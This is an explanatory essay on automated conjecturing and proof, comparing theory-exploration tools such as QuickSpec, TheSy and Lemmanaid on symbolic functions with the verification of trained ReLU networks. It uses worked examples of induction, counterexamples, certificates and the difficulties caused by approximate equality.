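# Automated conjecturing and certification of properties of neural network functions

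## What does it mean to conjecture and certify a property of a neural network?

Theory exploration is the automatic generation of conjectures about a given set of functions and datatypes, usually followed by testing and proof. For example, a program given addition and multiplication on the natural numbers generates candidate laws such as x + y = y + x, discards those that fail on random inputs, and passes the rest to a theorem prover. A general statement that survives the tests is called a conjecture, and it becomes a lemma if the prover proves it.

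Researchers built theory exploration programs for functions that a person has defined by equations. A trained neural network is also a function, but an optimisation procedure produces it by adjusting numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone reasoning about such a learned component has its architecture and weights, but no defining equations. How much of theory exploration carries over to learned components depends partly on neural network verification, a second field with its own ways of stating, testing and proving properties.

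Many laws found by theory exploration need a proof by induction. *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs* (Johansson and Smallbone, 2021) reports 23 laws of arithmetic from a run of QuickSpec, a theory-exploration program, and one of them is x + 0 = x. Suppose we define addition by the equations 0 + y = y and (n + 1) + y = (n + y) + 1. The law holds for x = 0, because the first equation gives 0 + 0 = 0. If n + 0 = n for some n, then the second equation gives (n + 1) + 0 = (n + 0) + 1 = n + 1, so the law also holds for n + 1. These two checks cover every natural number, because each one comes from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. The same kind of argument, called structural induction, works for lists and trees. They are also symbolic datatypes, which means that each value is built by finitely many uses of a few listed constructors. The inputs to a neural network are vectors of real numbers, and no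 such construction reaches every real number.

### The example network

A neural network computes a function f from real vectors to real vectors. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), applies an activation function, and passes the result to the next layer. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when it is zero.

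Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a ReLU network small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs, and biases of zero:

```
v11 = ReLU(x1 − x2)               v12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
v21 = ReLU(0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12)     v22 = ReLU(−0.5·v11 + 0.1·v12)
y1  = v21 − v22                   y2  = −v21 + v22
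```

The outputs y1 and y2 are scores for two classes, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. On the input (1, −1), the first hidden layer gives v11 = ReLU(2) = 2 and v12 = ReLU(0) = 0. The second layer gives v21 = ReLU(1) = 1 and v22 = ReLU(−1) = 0. The output is therefore (1, −1), and the prediction is class 1. Gopinath and colleagues also use four other inputs, and the same arithmetic gives the remaining rows of this table.

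| Input (x1, x2) | v11 | v12 | v21 | v22 | Output (y1, y2) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | (0.3, −0.3) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 2 |

Twelve weights determine this function. For comparison, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists about 13,000 parameters for the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the field's oldest benchmark, and 138 million for the image classifier VGGNet-16.

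Even a tiny network can be hard to interpret. Bollig compares two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The weights of the first are all 0, 1 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes max(x1, x2) exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). These three results suggest that it approximates the maximum, but that conjecture fails badly on (−10, −10), where all three hidden neurons are off and the network returns its output bias, 0.07.

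### Preconditions and postconditions

A claim about a network therefore has to name the inputs it covers. Verification researchers mostly write properties in the form "for every x, if P(x), then Q(f(x))", which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) takes as standard. The precondition P is a condition on the input, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the output. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Here P is a set of intervals for the network's five input measurements, and Q is a constraint on the scores of its five possible advisories. Local robustness has the same form. P(x) holds when x lies within a stated distance of a particular image, and Q holds when the predicted class is the one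 the network assigns to that image.

Some properties compare two runs of a network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a house-price model whose estimate should not fall when the floor area rises. Such a property fits the form above if we treat two copies of the network as one function that takes both inputs.

A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. One claim about the example network is that x1 > x2 implies y1 > y2. The first three inputs in the table satisfy both conditions. The claim doesn't apply to the input (0, 1), because x1 < x2. The input (4, 3) is a counterexample, because 4 > 3 but y1 = −0.2 and y2 = 0.2. The claim does hold under the narrower precondition that x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. In that case v12 and v22 are both zero, v21 is 0.5·(x1 − x2), and y1 − y2 equals x1 − x2, which is positive.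 Gopinath and colleagues search for such preconditions automatically, as decision patterns that fix some neurons as on or off.

### Tests, statistical guarantees and proofs

The input (4, 3) lies in a large region of failures, so random testing would soon find one. Other false claims are harder to catch. For example, the claim that y1 ≤ 0.99 for every input in the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1 is false, because the corner (1, −1) gives y1 = 1. But the violating inputs form a sliver around that corner that covers only about one part in 23,000 of the square. QuickSpec tests its conjectures on 1,000 random cases by default. A uniform random sample of 1,000 points from the square would miss the sliver about 96% of the time, and the false claim would pass as a conjecture.

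The same thousand runs can also support a statistical guarantee. If 1,000 independent draws produce no violation, then with 95% confidence the probability of a violation on another draw is below 0.3%. That bound is correct here, since the true probability is about 0.004%, but it can hold even when the claim is false. It also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover someone who deliberately picks inputs from the corner to cause an error.

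For large networks, a probabilistic guarantee may be the best available. Where a formal proof is not feasible, Gopinath and colleagues suggest requiring that the probability that the postcondition holds, given the precondition, exceed a chosen threshold. The verification tool NNV has a mode built on conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates error rates on sample data. Kaulen and colleagues report that this mode works better on large networks than the tool's other modes but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

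A proof covers every point of the square without using a sample or assuming a distribution. The claim is true if the bound is 1 instead of 0.99. On the square, x1 − x2 is at most 2, so v11 ≤ 2. Since v12 is never negative, 0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12 is at most 1, so v21 ≤ 1. Since v22 is never negative either, y1 = v21 − v22 is at most 1.

### Soundness, completeness and certificates

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and looks for a proof or a counterexample. It is sound if whatever it certifies is true of the model it analyses, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its class. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, because a program can be sound by returning "unknown" on every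 query, and can settle every query by always returning "holds", whether or not the property does hold.

The developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, claim that it is sound in general and complete for ReLU networks. SobolBox samples inputs and then refines the extreme outputs by local optimisation, and its developer labels its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Both tools took part in the field's annual competition, where a correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Every query has a time limit, so even a complete tool, which is guaranteed to answer only eventually, can time out and score zero.

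Violations are easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the proposed counterexample. The competition depends on this because its organisers generally do not know the right verdict in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it. In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard execution program, and a violation counted against other tools' verdicts only if it met the original specification exactly.

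When a verifier claims that no counterexample exists, the organisers have nothing to run to check the claim. Cordeiro and colleagues propose that the verifier also produce a certificate, which is data that lets a separate, much simpler program confirm the property without repeating the search that found the proof. For example, the bounds v11 ≤ 2, v21 ≤ 1 and y1 ≤ 1 would certify that y1 ≤ 1 on the square, and the checker would need one line of arithmetic for each. Users then need to trust only the checker, even if the verifier is a large program with bugs. Certificates for realistic networks may be much longer. Finding a violation is an NP-complete problem even for simple networks, so few computer scientists expect every true property to have a short certificate.

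### What a proof leaves open

Three lines of arithmetic proved that y1 ≤ 1, but they did not show that this bound is useful or that it holds for a program running on a computer. Finding a statement worth proving, proving it, and knowing that the proof applies to the deployed system are separate tasks.

The last of them matters in practice. The proof above used exact real numbers, but a computer that works in binary floating point cannot store the weight 0.2 exactly and rounds after most operations. Ladner and colleagues concede that even their fixed reference run may not agree with the real arithmetic that many verifiers assume. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) explains that the field's standard language for properties keeps the property separate from the network so that tools can analyse the model file that will be deployed, rather than a re-encoded copy. This removes one source of error, but rounding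 remains a problem.

### The missing specification

A verifier has to be given the property it checks. In conventional software, the property comes from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. A trained network usually has no specification. Albarghouthi argues that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly, and that this is precisely why deep learning is attractive for these tasks. Bollig similarly argues that if we could write down which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need the network.

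The precondition is as much of a problem as the postcondition. A sensible specification would cover only the inputs that the network will receive in operation, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that for most tasks no precise definition of that set exists. Specifications usually cover small regions around the training examples instead.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, is a well-known example of neural networks that come with written properties to verify. Its designers wrote nine, working from the very large table of rules that the networks replace. Few other networks have such a table, so researchers have tended to fall back on local robustness, which can be stated without knowing anything about the task. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that verification work has largely concentrated on local robustness and a few similar properties. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems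 with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the shortage of written properties a "specification bottleneck" and proposes that large pretrained models draft candidate requirements, which formal checks and human reviewers would then filter. Albarghouthi, among others, thinks specification is harder than verification.

Ordinary programs often lack specifications too. Johansson and Smallbone observe that few programmers have the time or expertise to write detailed ones, and they offer QuickSpec's conjectures as a partial replacement. A programmer who writes a maximum function knows what it should do and can quickly tell whether a conjectured law is right. With a learned component there may be no such person, which makes automatic conjectures more valuable but also harder to judge. Conjectures derived from a network's behaviour describe what the network does, including its faults. For example, it is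 a true lemma that Bollig's second network returns 0.07 whenever x1 = x2 ≤ 0, and only someone who knows the network should compute a maximum can recognise this as a bug.

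## How do programs find and prove lemmas about symbolic functions?

QuickSpec, the program that found the 23 laws of arithmetic, works on functions written in the programming language Haskell. It has no built-in knowledge of arithmetic. The user gives it a signature, which is a list of functions and constants with their types. For the arithmetic run, Johansson and Smallbone listed 0, 1, addition and multiplication on the natural numbers, and gcd, which returns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They had QuickSpec finish exploring addition and multiplication before it added gcd, so it found the basic laws first. The whole run took about 5 seconds.

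### Building and testing terms

QuickSpec builds terms from the signature, starting with the smallest. Terms are expressions such as x + 0 or gcd(x, x + y). The size of a term is the number of functions, constants and variables in it, so x + 0 has size 3. By default, QuickSpec stops at size 7 for each side of an equation.

QuickSpec then evaluates the terms on its 1,000 random test cases and groups the terms that agree every time. Suppose the first test sets x = 2 and y = 2. The terms x + y, y + x, x·y and x + x all give 4, so they start in one group. If the next test sets x = 3 and y = 5, they give 8, 8, 15 and 6, so only x + y and y + x stay together. If these two also agree on the remaining tests, QuickSpec conjectures that x + y = y + x.

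Some older programs generated whole equations and tested each one. QuickSpec instead evaluates individual terms and records the results, which takes much less computation. A thousand terms form almost half a million pairs, but the program has to evaluate only the thousand terms to compare them all.

### Discarding redundant terms

The number of terms grows quickly with size. The constants 0 and 1, three variables, addition and multiplication give 50 terms of size 3, 1,000 of size 5 and 25,000 of size 7. Most of these are redundant, so QuickSpec skips every term that contains a part which a known law can simplify. For example, once it has found that x·0 = 0, it skips (x·0) + y, because the law rewrites that term to 0 + y.

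Discarding redundant terms helps more as terms grow, because larger terms are made of smaller ones. Only 16 of the 50 terms of size 3 and 69 of the 1,000 terms of size 5 compute something that no smaller or earlier term computes. A program that builds larger terms only from such terms has 1,892 candidates of size 7 to evaluate instead of 25,000, and it can remove many of those by applying laws such as commutativity.

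QuickSpec also removes redundant laws. It uses an equational theorem prover called Twee to check whether a candidate law follows from those already found, and drops it without testing if it does (Einarsdóttir, *Theory Exploration*, 2025). Some redundancy remains because the program can find a special case before the general law. For example, the arithmetic output includes x·(y + y) = y·(x + x), which follows from the distributive law. QuickSpec found this special case first because its sides have size 5, while one side of the distributive law has size 7.

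Most of the 23 laws are familiar, such as commutativity and associativity, but others are more specific to gcd. One is gcd(x·x, 2) = gcd(x, 2), which holds because 2 is prime. With 4 in place of 2, it would fail at x = 2, since gcd(4, 4) = 4 but gcd(2, 4) = 2. QuickSpec found this law by testing alone and proved none of the 23.

### Laws that hold only under a condition

Johansson and Smallbone also ran QuickSpec on a library for maps, which store values under keys. The signature contained the empty map and the functions insert, delete and lookup. QuickSpec produced 11 laws, including insert k v (insert k v2 m) = insert k v m, which means that inserting under an existing key overwrites the old value.

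A programmer might also expect the order of two insertions not to matter. QuickSpec did not conjecture this, because it is false when both insertions use the same key. The law needs the precondition k ≠ k2, and QuickSpec considers only conditions that the user has declared. Johansson and Smallbone declared inequality between keys. They also raised the number of tests to 10,000, since false conditional laws are harder to catch, and raised the size limit to 8, since a condition adds 1 to a law's size. QuickSpec then found four conditional laws, including these two:

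```
k ≠ k2  implies  insert k v (insert k2 v2 m) = insert k2 v2 (insert k v m)
k ≠ k2  implies  insert k v (delete k2 m)    = delete k2 (insert k v m)
```

Together with the unconditional laws, they completely specify the map operations. Anyone can use them to work out the result of any sequence of insertions and deletions without looking at the code. For example, suppose we store b under key 7 and a under key 2, and then delete key 7:

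```
delete 7 (insert 2 a (insert 7 b empty))
  = insert 2 a (delete 7 (insert 7 b empty))     the keys 2 and 7 differ
  = insert 2 a (delete 7 empty)                  delete k (insert k v m) = delete k m
  = insert 2 a empty                             delete k empty = empty
```

QuickSpec cannot tell that its specification is complete. Johansson and Smallbone checked this by hand.

### A proof by induction, and where it stalls

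Random tests on lists also suggest the law rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs, where ++ joins two lists and rev reverses one. For example, reversing [1, 2] ++ [3] gives [3, 2, 1], which is also [3] ++ [2, 1]. To prove the law for all lists, we need the definitions of ++ and rev, in which [] is the empty list and x :: xs is the list with first element x and remainder xs.

```
[] ++ ys        = ys                  rev []        = []
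(x :: xs) ++ ys = x :: (xs ++ ys)     rev (x :: xs) = rev xs ++ [x]
```

We use structural induction on xs. In the base case xs is empty, so the left side is rev ([] ++ ys) = rev ys, and the right side is rev ys ++ rev [] = rev ys ++ []. The two sides are equal if joining an empty list on the right changes nothing. The definition of ++ covers only an empty list on the left, so the proof needs the lemma zs ++ [] = zs, even though it is obvious to a person. We prove the lemma by a separate induction on zs. The first equation gives [] ++ [] = []. If zs ++ [] = zs, then (z :: zs) ++ [] = z :: (zs ++ []) = z :: zs.

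For the induction step, we assume the law for xs and try to prove it for x :: xs. The left side becomes

```
rev ((x :: xs) ++ ys) = rev (x :: (xs ++ ys))
                      = rev (xs ++ ys) ++ [x]
                      = (rev ys ++ rev xs) ++ [x]      by the assumption
```

and the right side becomes

```
rev ys ++ rev (x :: xs) = rev ys ++ (rev xs ++ [x])
```

The results differ only in their brackets, but the proof stalls. The function ++ is defined by cases on its left argument, which is now rev ys. Since ys is unknown, no equation applies. The missing lemma is associativity, (a ++ b) ++ c = a ++ (b ++ c), which we can prove by induction on a. If a is empty, both sides are b ++ c. If the lemma holds for a, then both sides for x :: a reduce to x :: (a ++ (b ++ c)), so it holds there too. Associativity then completes the induction step of the original proof.

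Neither lemma mentions rev, so a prover that only took the goal apart would not find them. In pure first-order logic, a prover can always do without such lemmas, because Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that every first-order theorem has a proof that uses only instances of parts of the theorem and the axioms, although such a proof can be enormously long. This guarantee fails when induction is added, because the prover has to choose a statement to prove by induction, and for some theorems no statement made from pieces of the goal will work.

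Sometimes the lemma to prove is more general than the goal. For example, a ++ (b ++ a) = (a ++ b) ++ a is a special case of associativity. Induction on a assumes this equation for a, but the step for x :: a leads to a ++ (b ++ (x :: a)), which the assumption does not cover. The general law with three different lists is easier to prove because its induction hypothesis is also more general.

### Programs that prove their own conjectures

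A theory exploration program can supply in advance the lemmas that a prover needs but cannot get from the goal. HipSpec, for example, takes a theorem and runs QuickSpec on the theorem's functions to generate conjectures. It then applies structural induction to each conjecture and sends the resulting subgoals to an external first-order prover. Later proofs, including the proof of the original theorem, can use each proved conjecture as a lemma.

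Johansson and Smallbone measured the effect of the lemmas separately by running the theorem prover Vampire on 50 theorems about lists and numbers. Vampire supports induction but has no real lemma discovery, and on its own it proved 7 of the theorems. When QuickSpec supplied conjectures for Vampire to prove first, the total rose to 25. The additional theorems included rev (rev xs) = xs. A 90-line shell script was enough to connect the two programs. HipSpec had earlier proved 44 of the same 50.

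A later experiment shows that lemmas are only part of the difficulty. Vampire has more than 100 options that control its search. Einarsdóttir and her colleagues trained schedules (timed sequences of option settings) for inductive problems. The table gives the number of proofs found on a larger benchmark collection.

| Vampire's settings | Without QuickSpec's lemmas | With QuickSpec's lemmas |
|---|---|---|
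| Default | 102 | 143 |
| Schedule trained without lemmas | 236 | 263 |
| Schedule trained with lemmas | 237 | 288 |

Better search settings alone helped more than lemmas alone, and using both helped most. The researchers trained the schedules on the same collection, so the gains from training may be smaller on new problems.

Hipster brings QuickSpec to users of Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs with a small trusted core). If Hipster can prove a conjecture by routine reasoning, such as simplification with known equations, it discards the conjecture as trivial. It keeps conjectures as lemmas when their proofs need harder reasoning, usually induction, and leaves unproved ones to the user.

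*Theory Exploration Powered By Deductive Synthesis* (Singher and Itzhaky, 2020) introduced TheSy, which replaces random tests with symbolic ones. For lists, it uses the examples [], [v1] and [v2, v1], where v1 and v2 stand for any elements. TheSy substitutes these examples into its terms and simplifies the results with known equations. If two terms become equal for every example, it conjectures that they are always equal. An example with variables can cover infinitely many concrete lists, and TheSy does not need a random data generator, which can be slow for large nested types.

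TheSy's prover then attempts one level of induction on each conjecture. It can skip the base case because the empty list was already among the examples. If a proof needs a nested induction, TheSy relies on finding the inner statement as a separate lemma. TheSy adds each new lemma to its known equations and starts the search again.

TheSy needs this feedback to find the law rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs. With xs = [v2, v1], it simplifies the left side to (rev ys ++ [v1]) ++ [v2] and the right side to rev ys ++ [v1, v2]. Without the associativity of ++, it cannot show that these are equal, so it does not conjecture the law. Once it has proved associativity, the two sides match and the proof succeeds. A program that tests on concrete lists would conjecture the law immediately, but its prover would still need associativity as a lemma.

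TheSy proved 187 of 311 benchmark problems, most of which need induction. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 proved 75 and 70, but CVC4 proved 260 with its own conjecture generator on. That generator is guided by the theorem being proved, while TheSy explores the definitions without using the theorem. The test also didn't measure the benefit of reusing lemmas across problems, because TheSy had to start from nothing on each one.

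Singher and Itzhaky also compared TheSy with Hipster on 85 sets of definitions. They measured how many of each program's lemmas followed from the other's, because counting lemmas would have rewarded trivial ones. TheSy did better on 65 sets and equally well on 6. It was much faster on the easier sets but took slightly longer in total.

### Conjecturing with language models

QuickSpec and TheSy search through every small term, but human lemmas tend to have a few recurring shapes. Einarsdóttir and her co-workers extracted 22,767 equations from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public library for Isabelle, and replaced the function names with blanks. Just 266 of the resulting templates covered more than half of the equations. The template for distributivity is

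```
?F x (?G y z) = ?G (?F x y) (?F x z)
```

Filling the blanks with multiplication and addition gives a true law. Swapping the two gives x + (y·z) = (x + y)·(x + z), which is false for most numbers.

In *Lemmanaid* (Alhessi, First and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the template. The model reads the names, types and definitions of functions and proposes the shape of a lemma. A symbolic program then fills the blanks with every combination of functions whose types fit. The researchers tested whether Lemmanaid could recover lemmas people had written. With a small open model of 6.7 billion parameters and five attempts per lemma, it recovered 50% on a test set from Isabelle's main library and 28% on newer, more varied projects from the archive. When trained to write whole lemmas instead, the same model recovered at most 41% and 20%, respectively.

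These scores depend on a considerable hint, because the model received the list of functions that each lemma contains. It did not have to choose which functions to combine in a lemma, which is a large part of the work when someone starts on a new theory.

Lemmanaid's output is also less reliable than QuickSpec's, because Lemmanaid does not test its conjectures. Alhessi and colleagues sorted 5,110 of them with Isabelle's automatic provers and counterexample finders. About 34% matched the human-written lemmas, and the provers confirmed that another 20% were true. The tools found counterexamples to 21% and could not settle the remaining 25%.

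Other systems learn to conjecture from their own successes. Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban trained a model to help prove that two programs compute the same integer sequence. The model proposes statements to use in an induction, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. They then train the model on the statements that worked and repeat the process. Einarsdóttir reports that this method solved many more problems than comparable ones. Another system, Minimo, starts from axioms and rewards its model for conjectures that are provable but hard to prove. So far it has worked only in simple settings such as propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

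In program verification, the goal is usually fixed and the prover lacks the lemmas to reach it. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LemmaNet, a lemma-discovery system for C programs. A standard tool translates each claim about a program into a logical formula to be proved, called a verification condition. The formula can be much harder to read than the claim. For example, one Linux function reads a string two characters at a time, and the claim is that the reading position never falls below its starting point. This is obvious because the position only moves forward, but the formula fills most of a page with details of memory and integer arithmetic.

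LemmaNet first has a language model restate the claim in simple terms and prove that version in Rocq, another proof assistant. The model then compares the simple version with the official formula and proposes helper lemmas to connect them. For the Linux function, one helper lemma states that moving an address forward within its block of memory keeps it above any earlier address in that block. If a lemma doesn't fit as the proof develops, the model revises it. An error in the simple version cannot make the result unsound, because Rocq checks the final proof against the official formula.

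LemmaNet proved 364 of 941 verification conditions from real C programs, or 39%. AutoRocq, the proof-writing program it builds on, proved 287 with the same language model and limits. Removing either part of the lemma discovery lowered LemmaNet's total, to 328 without the lemmas prepared in advance and to 302 without the revisions.

Machine-written formal proof has advanced quickly. By 2025, as Alhessi and colleagues note, provers that train on variants of the problem they are trying to solve had contributed to gold-medal results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. LemmaNet proved 46% of the conditions from mostly small benchmark programs but only 22% of those from larger projects such as the Linux kernel, which suggests that large programs remain harder. Zhao and colleagues used a model from December 2025 and allowed 10 minutes or 100 steps per condition, so newer models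 with more time could well do better.

### Limits on symbolic ground

Discarding redundant terms slows the growth of the search but does not stop it. Johansson and Smallbone report that QuickSpec becomes impractical with about 30 functions or terms larger than about size 9. TheSy builds terms only two function applications deep because going deeper took far longer and produced few useful lemmas. Templates allow a search to reach larger statements, but only those whose shape someone has supplied or a model has learned.

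Testing also limits which functions a program can explore. Benchmarks often represent the number n as n applications of "add 1" to zero. A random test of 5 to the power 8 then builds a value with 390,625 layers, and QuickSpec timed out on three of the 50 theorems for similar reasons. Infinite structures, such as endless streams, need special methods for both testing and proof. Real numbers are also a problem because a computer cannot represent most of them exactly. In *Automated Conjecturing in QuickSpec*, Johansson and Smallbone (2021) used test data with only rational components for octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. They argue that this is safe because the operations are continuous, so an equation that holds for all rational values also holds for all real ones.

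The user may have to do a lot of preparation. When Johansson and Smallbone explored a library for composing music, QuickSpec at first found no laws about playing two pieces in sequence, because the random tests included a tempo of zero, which caused a division by zero. After they fixed this, QuickSpec conjectured that all rests are equal, whatever their length. The test for equality compared only the notes played, so it missed silence at the end of a piece.

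### What makes a lemma interesting?

Since the first conjecturing programs, researchers have disagreed about how to pick out worthwhile statements. AM, written by Douglas Lenat in the 1970s, used several hundred hand-written rules, each adding to a score for interestingness. Starting from sets and a few operations on them, it arrived at the natural numbers and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed statements about graphs and kept those that held for every graph in a fixed library. Because it could not generate new examples, many of its conjectures were false. HR, developed by Simon Colton around 2000, combined rules for inventing concepts with a program that finds examples satisfying given axioms. HR discovered integer sequences that nobody had defined before.

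QuickSpec treats a law as interesting if it does not follow from the laws already found. Hipster also requires a lemma to be hard to prove. According to Einarsdóttir, a good conjecture should be plausible, apply to a reasonable range of cases, and be new, easy to understand and useful. Usefulness is easiest to measure when there is a theorem to prove, because one can check whether a lemma makes the proof possible. Without such a goal, researchers mostly compare a program's output with what human experts have written.

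That comparison can give very different results for the same program. In one run on the octonions, with only multiplication, inverse and the number 1 in the signature, QuickSpec found 14 laws in under two seconds. Johansson and Smallbone counted 12 of them as interesting because mathematicians had given them standard names. Alhessi and colleagues used a whole Isabelle project on the octonions, with 350 lemmas. QuickSpec produced several thousand laws but recovered 23% of the human lemmas, while Lemmanaid recovered 79%. Part of the gap arises because the people who wrote the project included, for convenience, simple facts that follow from other lemmas, which QuickSpec discards by design.

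A human library is also an incomplete standard, since it contains only what its authors thought of and chose to write down. Lemmanaid's conjectures for Isabelle's main library included 1,043 true statements that matched none of the human-written lemmas. These statements did not raise Lemmanaid's score, whether they were valuable or trivial.

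## Why is a learned function harder to prove things about than a symbolic datatype?

QuickSpec and TheSy rely on features of symbolic datatypes that a trained network's inputs and outputs mostly lack. Four differences matter for conjecturing and proof.

| | Function on a symbolic datatype | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Constructors reach every input in finitely many steps | No constructors reach every real vector |
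| Definition | A few equations to rewrite with | A long formula full of weights |
| Equality | Laws hold exactly | Laws hold approximately, often with exceptions |
| Counterexamples | Usually small and easy to hit | Can fill a tiny part of a high-dimensional space |

### The maximum, as a program and as a network

The maximum function exists in both forms, so we can compare the two directly. For lists of natural numbers, two equations define it:

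```
largest []        = 0
largest (x :: xs) = max x (largest xs)
```

The result does not depend on the order of the list. We can reach any reordering by repeatedly swapping neighbours, so it is enough to prove that one swap changes nothing, wherever in the list it happens:

```
largest (ps ++ (x :: y :: zs)) = largest (ps ++ (y :: x :: zs))
```

We use induction on ps, the part of the list before the swap. If ps is empty, the two sides reduce to max x (max y (largest zs)) and max y (max x (largest zs)), which are equal because both are the largest of the same three numbers. If the law holds for ps, adding an element p to the front turns each side into max p of the old side, so the two remain equal. The law therefore holds for lists of every length.

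In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to output the maximum of four integers between 0 and 63. Each network scores the 64 possible answers and predicts the one with the highest score. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. For such a network, the law becomes the claim that reordering any of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs leaves the prediction unchanged. This claim covers only inputs of four integers, and it may be false.

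The architecture does not guarantee that the network gives the same answer when the four numbers are reordered. The network adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence and reads its answer off at the last position, so the fourth number enters the calculation differently from the other three. Gross and colleagues found that the position terms are small and barely affect accuracy, but they are not zero. A prover would have to show that they never change which of two close scores is higher. The alternative is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A fifth number would raise that to more than a billion, and the researchers found this approach feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

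### Inputs without constructors

Structural induction works on vectors, which are lists of real numbers, by adding elements to shorter lists. But the example network accepts only lists of length two, so its inputs differ only in their elements. No finite set of constructors can build every real number in finitely many steps, because there are only countably many finite expressions and, as Georg Cantor proved, uncountably many real numbers.

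A network receives real numbers even when its input data comes from a symbolic datatype. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Their example is an input with the two values "Yes" and "No", encoded as 0 and 1. A user can tell the verifier that the input is either 0 or 1, but each such choice greatly increases the computation needed, and ten of them give 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole interval also covers the two real cases, but a counterexample may lie at a value such as 0.97, which encodes neither answer.

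### A formula instead of equations

The induction step for largest worked because its definition has an equation for a list with one more element in front. We can also substitute each line of the example network's definition into the next and write y1 as a single formula in x1 and x2. But the formula contains nested ReLUs, and ReLU(z) simplifies only if we know the sign of z. Four neurons allow up to 16 combinations of on and off, and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The earlier proof that y1 > y2 when x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 was short because this precondition determines the sign of z for every neuron.

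Symbolic definitions can also suggest missing lemmas. The proof about rev stalled on a term containing ++, and the missing lemma was about ++. A network's formula contains only weights, sums and ReLUs, so when a proof stalls, there is no named function to look for a lemma about.

A proof about `largest` applies to every program that satisfies its two equations. Gross and colleagues note that networks trained for the same task can have very different weights even when they perform equally well. A proof that depends on one network's weights may therefore fail for another.

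In one respect, networks are easier to prove things about. A ReLU network has no recursion, so it has finitely many cases, and a complete verifier could in principle check them all. But no program can decide every equation between recursive functions on the natural numbers.

### Approximate equality breaks pruning

Bollig's second network only approximates the maximum function, so a program that tests for exact equality would never match the two. QuickSpec lets users redefine equality, as Johansson and Smallbone did for music. For a network, the natural choice is to treat two outputs as equal if they differ by at most some tolerance ε.

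Equality within a tolerance ε is not transitive. With ε = 0.01, 0.500 counts as equal to 0.508, and 0.508 to 0.516, but 0.500 does not count as equal to 0.516. QuickSpec sorts terms into groups that agree on every test, and no consistent grouping exists for these outputs. Rounding every output to two decimals would restore the groups, but it would separate 0.5049 from 0.5051.

Approximate laws cause more trouble for pruning, because composing functions can enlarge a small error. Suppose a program explores the functions g(x) = x + 0.01 and k(x) = 10x, and accepts the law g(x) = x because the two sides never differ by more than 0.01. It then skips every term that contains g(x), since the law simplifies g(x) to x. Applying g a hundred times gives x + 1, but the program would simplify this to x. It would also treat k(k(k(g(x)))), which is 1000x + 10, as equal to k(k(k(x))), which is 1000x.

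These errors arise in two ways. First, tolerances add along a chain. If s is within ε of t, and t is within ε of u, then s is only guaranteed to be within 2ε of u. Second, functions can magnify errors. A function has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between the corresponding inputs. If L = 10 and ε = 0.01, applying the function once allows an error of 0.1, applying it twice allows 1, and applying it three times allows 10.

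The proof about largest also used a chain, and its induction gave an exact law for every length. For a network, the same induction gives only a bound that gets worse with length. Reversing four numbers takes six swaps of neighbours, so if each swap may change the network's output by up to 0.01, the reversal may change it by up to 0.06. Reversing a hundred numbers takes 4,950 swaps, and the bound grows to 49.5.

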